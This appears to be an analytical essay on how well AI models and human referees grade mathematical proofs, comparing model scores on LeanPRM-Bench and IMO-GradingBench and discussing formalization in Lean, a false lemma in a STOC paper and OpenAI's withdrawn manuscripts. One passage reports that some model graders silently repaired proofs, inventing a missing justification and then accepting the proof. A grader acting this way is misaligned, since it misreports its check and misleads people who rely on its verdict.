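The test set, LeanPRM-Bench, has 100 correct proofs and 100 incorrect ones. A grader labels every step and scores a point only if all its labels for a proof match the formal labels. Every step after an error also counts as incorrect, so the grader has to accept every step of a correct proof and, in an incorrect proof, identify the step where Lean failed as the first error. A grader that accepted every step would score 50%.

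The researchers chose the test set before they filtered the collection, and 30 of the 100 incorrect proofs had a first error in one of the formal classes. At the rates in the table above, about 25 of those 30 flagged steps would have been sound, so even a perfect grader would have lost about 12 points. They replaced all 30 proofs and tested every model on the replacements.

The next table shows the results and the same graders' results on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of Olympiad proofs marked by humans. The second column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected.

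| Grader | LeanPRM-Bench: all step labels match | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Small model trained on Lean labels | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Small model, longer training on Lean labels | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Small model trained on human labels | 60.3% | 57.0% |

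### How much of the disagreement is label error

In the audit of 99 whole proofs before filtering, Opus 5 agreed with 78 of the labels, so a grader that agreed with Opus 5 on every proof would have scored 79%. The commercial models' scores were close to that, although the audit covered only whether a proof contained an error, not where the error was.

The filter improved the labels, so the benchmark needs its own estimate. The two mathematical classes in the audit make up about half of the incorrect proofs that survived the filter. If the benchmark has the same mix, about 50 of its incorrect proofs belong to these classes, and the judge would call the flagged step sound in about 22 of them. A grader that agreed with the judge would miss those 22 labels and score 89%, even with no other mistakes. If the other four mathematical classes are equally unreliable, the grader would miss 43 labels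 in total and score 78%.

The four models each disagreed with between 39 and 57 labels, so faulty labels could account for anything from two fifths of Sonnet 5's disagreements to all of Opus 5's. Sampling error widens that range, because with only 60 audited steps the sound share in those two classes could be from about 32% to 56%.

This estimate assumes the judge, Opus 5, is right, but Opus 5 is also one of the four graders. When it calls a flagged step sound, the label may be wrong, or Opus 5 may have missed the error. Counting disagreements doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the proofs.

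All four models mislabelled the same 26 proofs in one set of runs, and two of these show how mixed the disagreements are. The first starts with 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26, and the task is to find four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are less than 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. The fifth step repeatedly removes two numbers with the same pattern, whose product is a square. Lean failed at this step, so the label places the first error there.

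But the fifth step seems sound. While more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so n numbers give at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. The gap is in the sixth step, which lists the square roots of the products and assumes there are as many distinct roots as pairs. Two pairs can have the same root, since 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The gap is easy to close, because the product of those four numbers is 4⁴, a fourth power. The Lean line for the fifth step indexes the pairs by their roots, which may be why it failed one step before the gap.

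Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the sixth step as the first error, while Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 marked the whole proof as correct. The benchmark counts all four answers as wrong, but the sixth step seems to be a more accurate answer than the label.

The second proof is supposed to produce two different numbers at which a sum of quadratic functions is zero. It stops after its nineteenth step, which only introduces a name for a sum, and all four models accepted every step. Under LeanPRM's convention, the last step of an unfinished proof is labeled incorrect, but the graders' instructions did not mention this, and each sentence may well be true. A grader that accepts every step has still understood the proof if it marks the whole proof incorrect, but accepting the whole proof as well is a serious mistake.

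If a model were right about all 26 proofs, its score would rise by 13 points. With that increase, the four scores would lie between about 85% and 93%, but the models can't all be right about every proof because they disagree on the fourth-power one. An expert working at the pace of the QEDBench markers could read all 26 in about 20 hours, and we would learn more about the four graders from that than from testing a fifth.

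### The same graders on human-marked proofs

IMO-GradingBench avoids formalization errors because its labels come from people. Luong and colleagues built it from model-written proofs of 30 problems, which experts had marked on the Olympiad scale from 0 to 7. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count only a 7 as correct, so a proof that lost one point for a minor slip counts as incorrect.

Among the commercial models, Opus 5 drops from first place on LeanPRM-Bench to third on the human-marked proofs, Fable 5.1 and Sol each move up one place, and Sonnet 5 stays last. Opus 5 may have had a small advantage on LeanPRM-Bench, because its own audit determined which classes of label were removed. But chance could also explain the change. With 200 proofs, each LeanPRM-Bench score has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, and the human-marked proofs cover only 30 problems. Neither column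 is a sound basis for choosing between these four graders.

A high score on LeanPRM-Bench is weak evidence of good grading when the grader has trained on similar labels. After longer training on Lean-derived labels, the small grader scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on LeanPRM-Bench but almost 14 points lower on the human-marked proofs. The same process produced the grader's training labels and the test, so the grader had probably learned the conventions and some of the typical faults of those labels, as well as some mathematics. It also improved on the human-marked proofs, so some of what it learned was general.

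Fable 5.1's balanced accuracy on the Olympiad proofs is 85.4%, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates average 14.6%. Sonnet 5's average 19.3%. These figures depend on the markers being right and on the graders' instructions, so a model's error rate means little without the prompt used. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models as graders on three human-marked collections, including these Olympiad proofs. The best and worst models were about 11 points apart in balanced accuracy. But switching one model, GPT-5.2, to a stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking lowered its balanced accuracy by up to 27 points, mainly because it began rejecting correct proofs.

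Naik and colleagues also found that some graders silently repaired proofs. In one case, a model invented the justification that a proof lacked and then accepted the proof. One of their better prompts made use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

### A false lemma in a refereed paper

The clearest recent case for human graders is a paper by Huy Tuan Pham from the 2025 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading refereed conference in theoretical computer science. Given a family of subsets of a finite set, a cover is a collection of sets such that every member of the family contains at least one of them. A set with k elements has weight p^k, where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so larger sets have smaller weights. A fractional cover can use part of a set and count only that part of its weight. One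 of Pham's main theorems is, roughly, that a low-weight fractional cover by sets of at most t elements can be turned into a low-weight ordinary cover if p is first reduced by a factor proportional to log t.

In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used Theo, a system of AI agents, to formalize the paper's two main theorems. They told Theo to follow the published proof exactly and warned that they would delete a correct proof by any other route. Most formalization projects accept any proof, but testing the published argument requires this restriction. Theo proved everything except one inequality, Lemma 2.9. The paper derives that inequality from Lemma 2.6, which Theo found to be false as stated.

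The proof of Lemma 2.6 replaces one structure built from sets, called a tower, with a smaller one. It assumes that whatever qualified the first tower also qualifies the second, which requires an unstated condition that doesn't always hold. The inclusion claimed in the lemma is false, for example, when p = 1/16 and the family consists of the set {0, 1, 2} and the ten one-element sets {3} to {12}. The argument is meant for families that have no cover with a total weight of 1/2 or less. This family qualifies because its minimum-weight cover has to include each of the ten one-element sets, which have weight 1/16 each, for a total of at least 10/16.

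An AI system found the counterexample, but that matters little because anyone can check it. It refutes the lemma under the paper's literal definitions, so it would be weaker evidence against the lemma if specialists read one of those definitions differently. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the theorem itself may be true. When they added Lemma 2.9 as an axiom, both main theorems followed. Under a strict standard, the referees accepted an incorrect proof, and nobody will know whether the gap can be repaired until someone finds another proof of Lemma 2.9.

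### False theorems, gaps and unstated conventions

Formalization exposes several kinds of fault, and missing one is not always a grading error. Accepting a proof of a false theorem is always an error, and the largest group of examples is Li and Zhang's fourteen inconsistent or contradicted claims.

A proof has a gap when its theorem may be true but its argument doesn't establish it. Pham's paper has a gap, and so did the published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju that Li and Zhang repaired. Both contain a false intermediate claim, so a grader asked to check every step should have rejected them. A referee asked only whether the theorem could be trusted was right to accept Charikar and Pabbaraju's theorem and may turn out to have been right to accept Pham's.

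A milder kind of gap appears in another STOC paper that Theo formalized, by Nikolai Gravin and Jianhao Jia. They study where to place a single facility, such as a library, so that people's total distance from it is small. Placing it at the median of people's positions in each coordinate makes the total distance at most a certain factor larger than the minimum, and the factor depends on how one measures distance. Part of the theorem is that this factor never decreases as a parameter of the distance measure grows, but the paper supports this only with a plot. The claim may well be true, but a strict grader would object to the lack of proof. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues left this claim out of the formal statement.

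Two results in the same paper also depend on an unstated convention. They use a prediction of the best location and add about cn copies of it to the n real positions, rounding the number of copies down to a whole number. With n = 10 and c = 0.25, this gives 2 copies instead of 2.5. The prediction then has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.25, and the stated bounds fail. The results were evidently meant for large n, where rounding makes almost no difference. The formal version assumes that cn is a whole number. A referee who accepted this omission, or most of the missing assumptions in the Annals papers, did nothing wrong.

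Theo formalized main results from five STOC papers, and the number of incorrect proofs among them depends on the standard used. One proof is incorrect if only a false claim within the argument counts as an error, and two are incorrect if an unproved clause also counts.

Formalization often supports the experts' judgment. Theo also produced a Lean version of OpenAI's unit-distance disproof that assumes only two results from earlier papers, and human reviewers confirmed that it follows the manuscript's strategy. This supports the mathematicians who had vouched for the disproof, just as Math, Inc.'s formalization of the sphere-packing paper supports the experts who had accepted it. But Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers, so a paper can be formalized even if its referees missed errors. The formalizer has to record every correction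 to show what the referees missed.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The manuscripts might help show whether errors are concentrated in proofs that Lean has not checked.

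A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and updating a citation.

It is unclear whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. A faithful formalization of the argument would have failed at the sign error, so any Lean proof must have differed from the manuscript or silently repaired it. Probably none of the three had one. Andrew Sutherland's concern about the release is also with the unformalized results, and he expects some of those proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

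But even if none of the three had a Lean proof, that would be weak evidence. All three withdrawals go back to a single error, and an error placed at random would fall among the unformalized results 58% of the time. Also, when formalization exposes an error before release, the developers can fix the manuscript or leave it out, so the formalized manuscripts should contain fewer errors for readers to find. A fair comparison would need the first drafts and a record of everything that changed during formalization.

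These errors are also weak evidence about human graders, because no referee had accepted the manuscripts. OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. He found only seven of them relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean.

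The release could still help researchers assess whatever process selected the proofs for publication. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so many attempts must have failed or been rejected. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If the company also released the rejected proofs, other researchers could estimate how often its selection process accepted incorrect proofs and rejected correct ones.

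Having a Lean proof for every result would not be enough either. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for every result. In September, it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean formalization. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the formalization and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

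If Hansen is right, the theorem has strong support, but the paper's argument has no formal label. An expert who approved the paper because of its Lean certificate would have relied on a check of a different argument.

### Why there is no error rate for referees yet

Calculating referees' false acceptance rate requires knowing how many incorrect proofs they rejected, but published papers include only the proofs they accepted. Suppose formalizers check 100 published proofs and find that 10 are incorrect. If the referees had rejected 90 other incorrect proofs, their false acceptance rate is 10%. If they had rejected only 10, it is 50%. Formalizing more published papers can show how often published proofs are wrong, but it cannot determine the false acceptance rate.

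Even that simpler figure can't be estimated reliably yet. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose their five STOC papers and avoided the parts about algorithms, which their system doesn't cover. In a random sample of five, one incorrect proof would still be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 62%. Li and Zhang also chose their own papers. Errors that formalization exposes attract more attention than papers that pass, so collecting published examples would exaggerate the share of incorrect proofs.

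A referee's decision is also a poor record of what the referee thought of the proof. Journals reject many correct papers because the results seem unimportant. They also accept papers whose referees checked the main ideas and trusted the authors with the details. If the proof in such a paper turns out to be wrong, counting it as a false acceptance assumes the referee agreed to check every line.

Exam and competition marks are better suited to this measurement, because markers judge the proof itself and the rejected proofs remain available. *LeanSide* and *FaithSieve* both compared Lean-based verdicts with human marks, but they assumed the human marks were correct. IMO-GradingBench has about 300 proofs that the markers passed and about 700 that they did not, and Lean can handle many problems at that level. Researchers could formalize a random sample from each group, without knowing the marks,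 and estimate the markers' error rates directly. The resulting formal labels would also show how much of the models' 15% to 19% average error on those proofs comes from the markers' mistakes.
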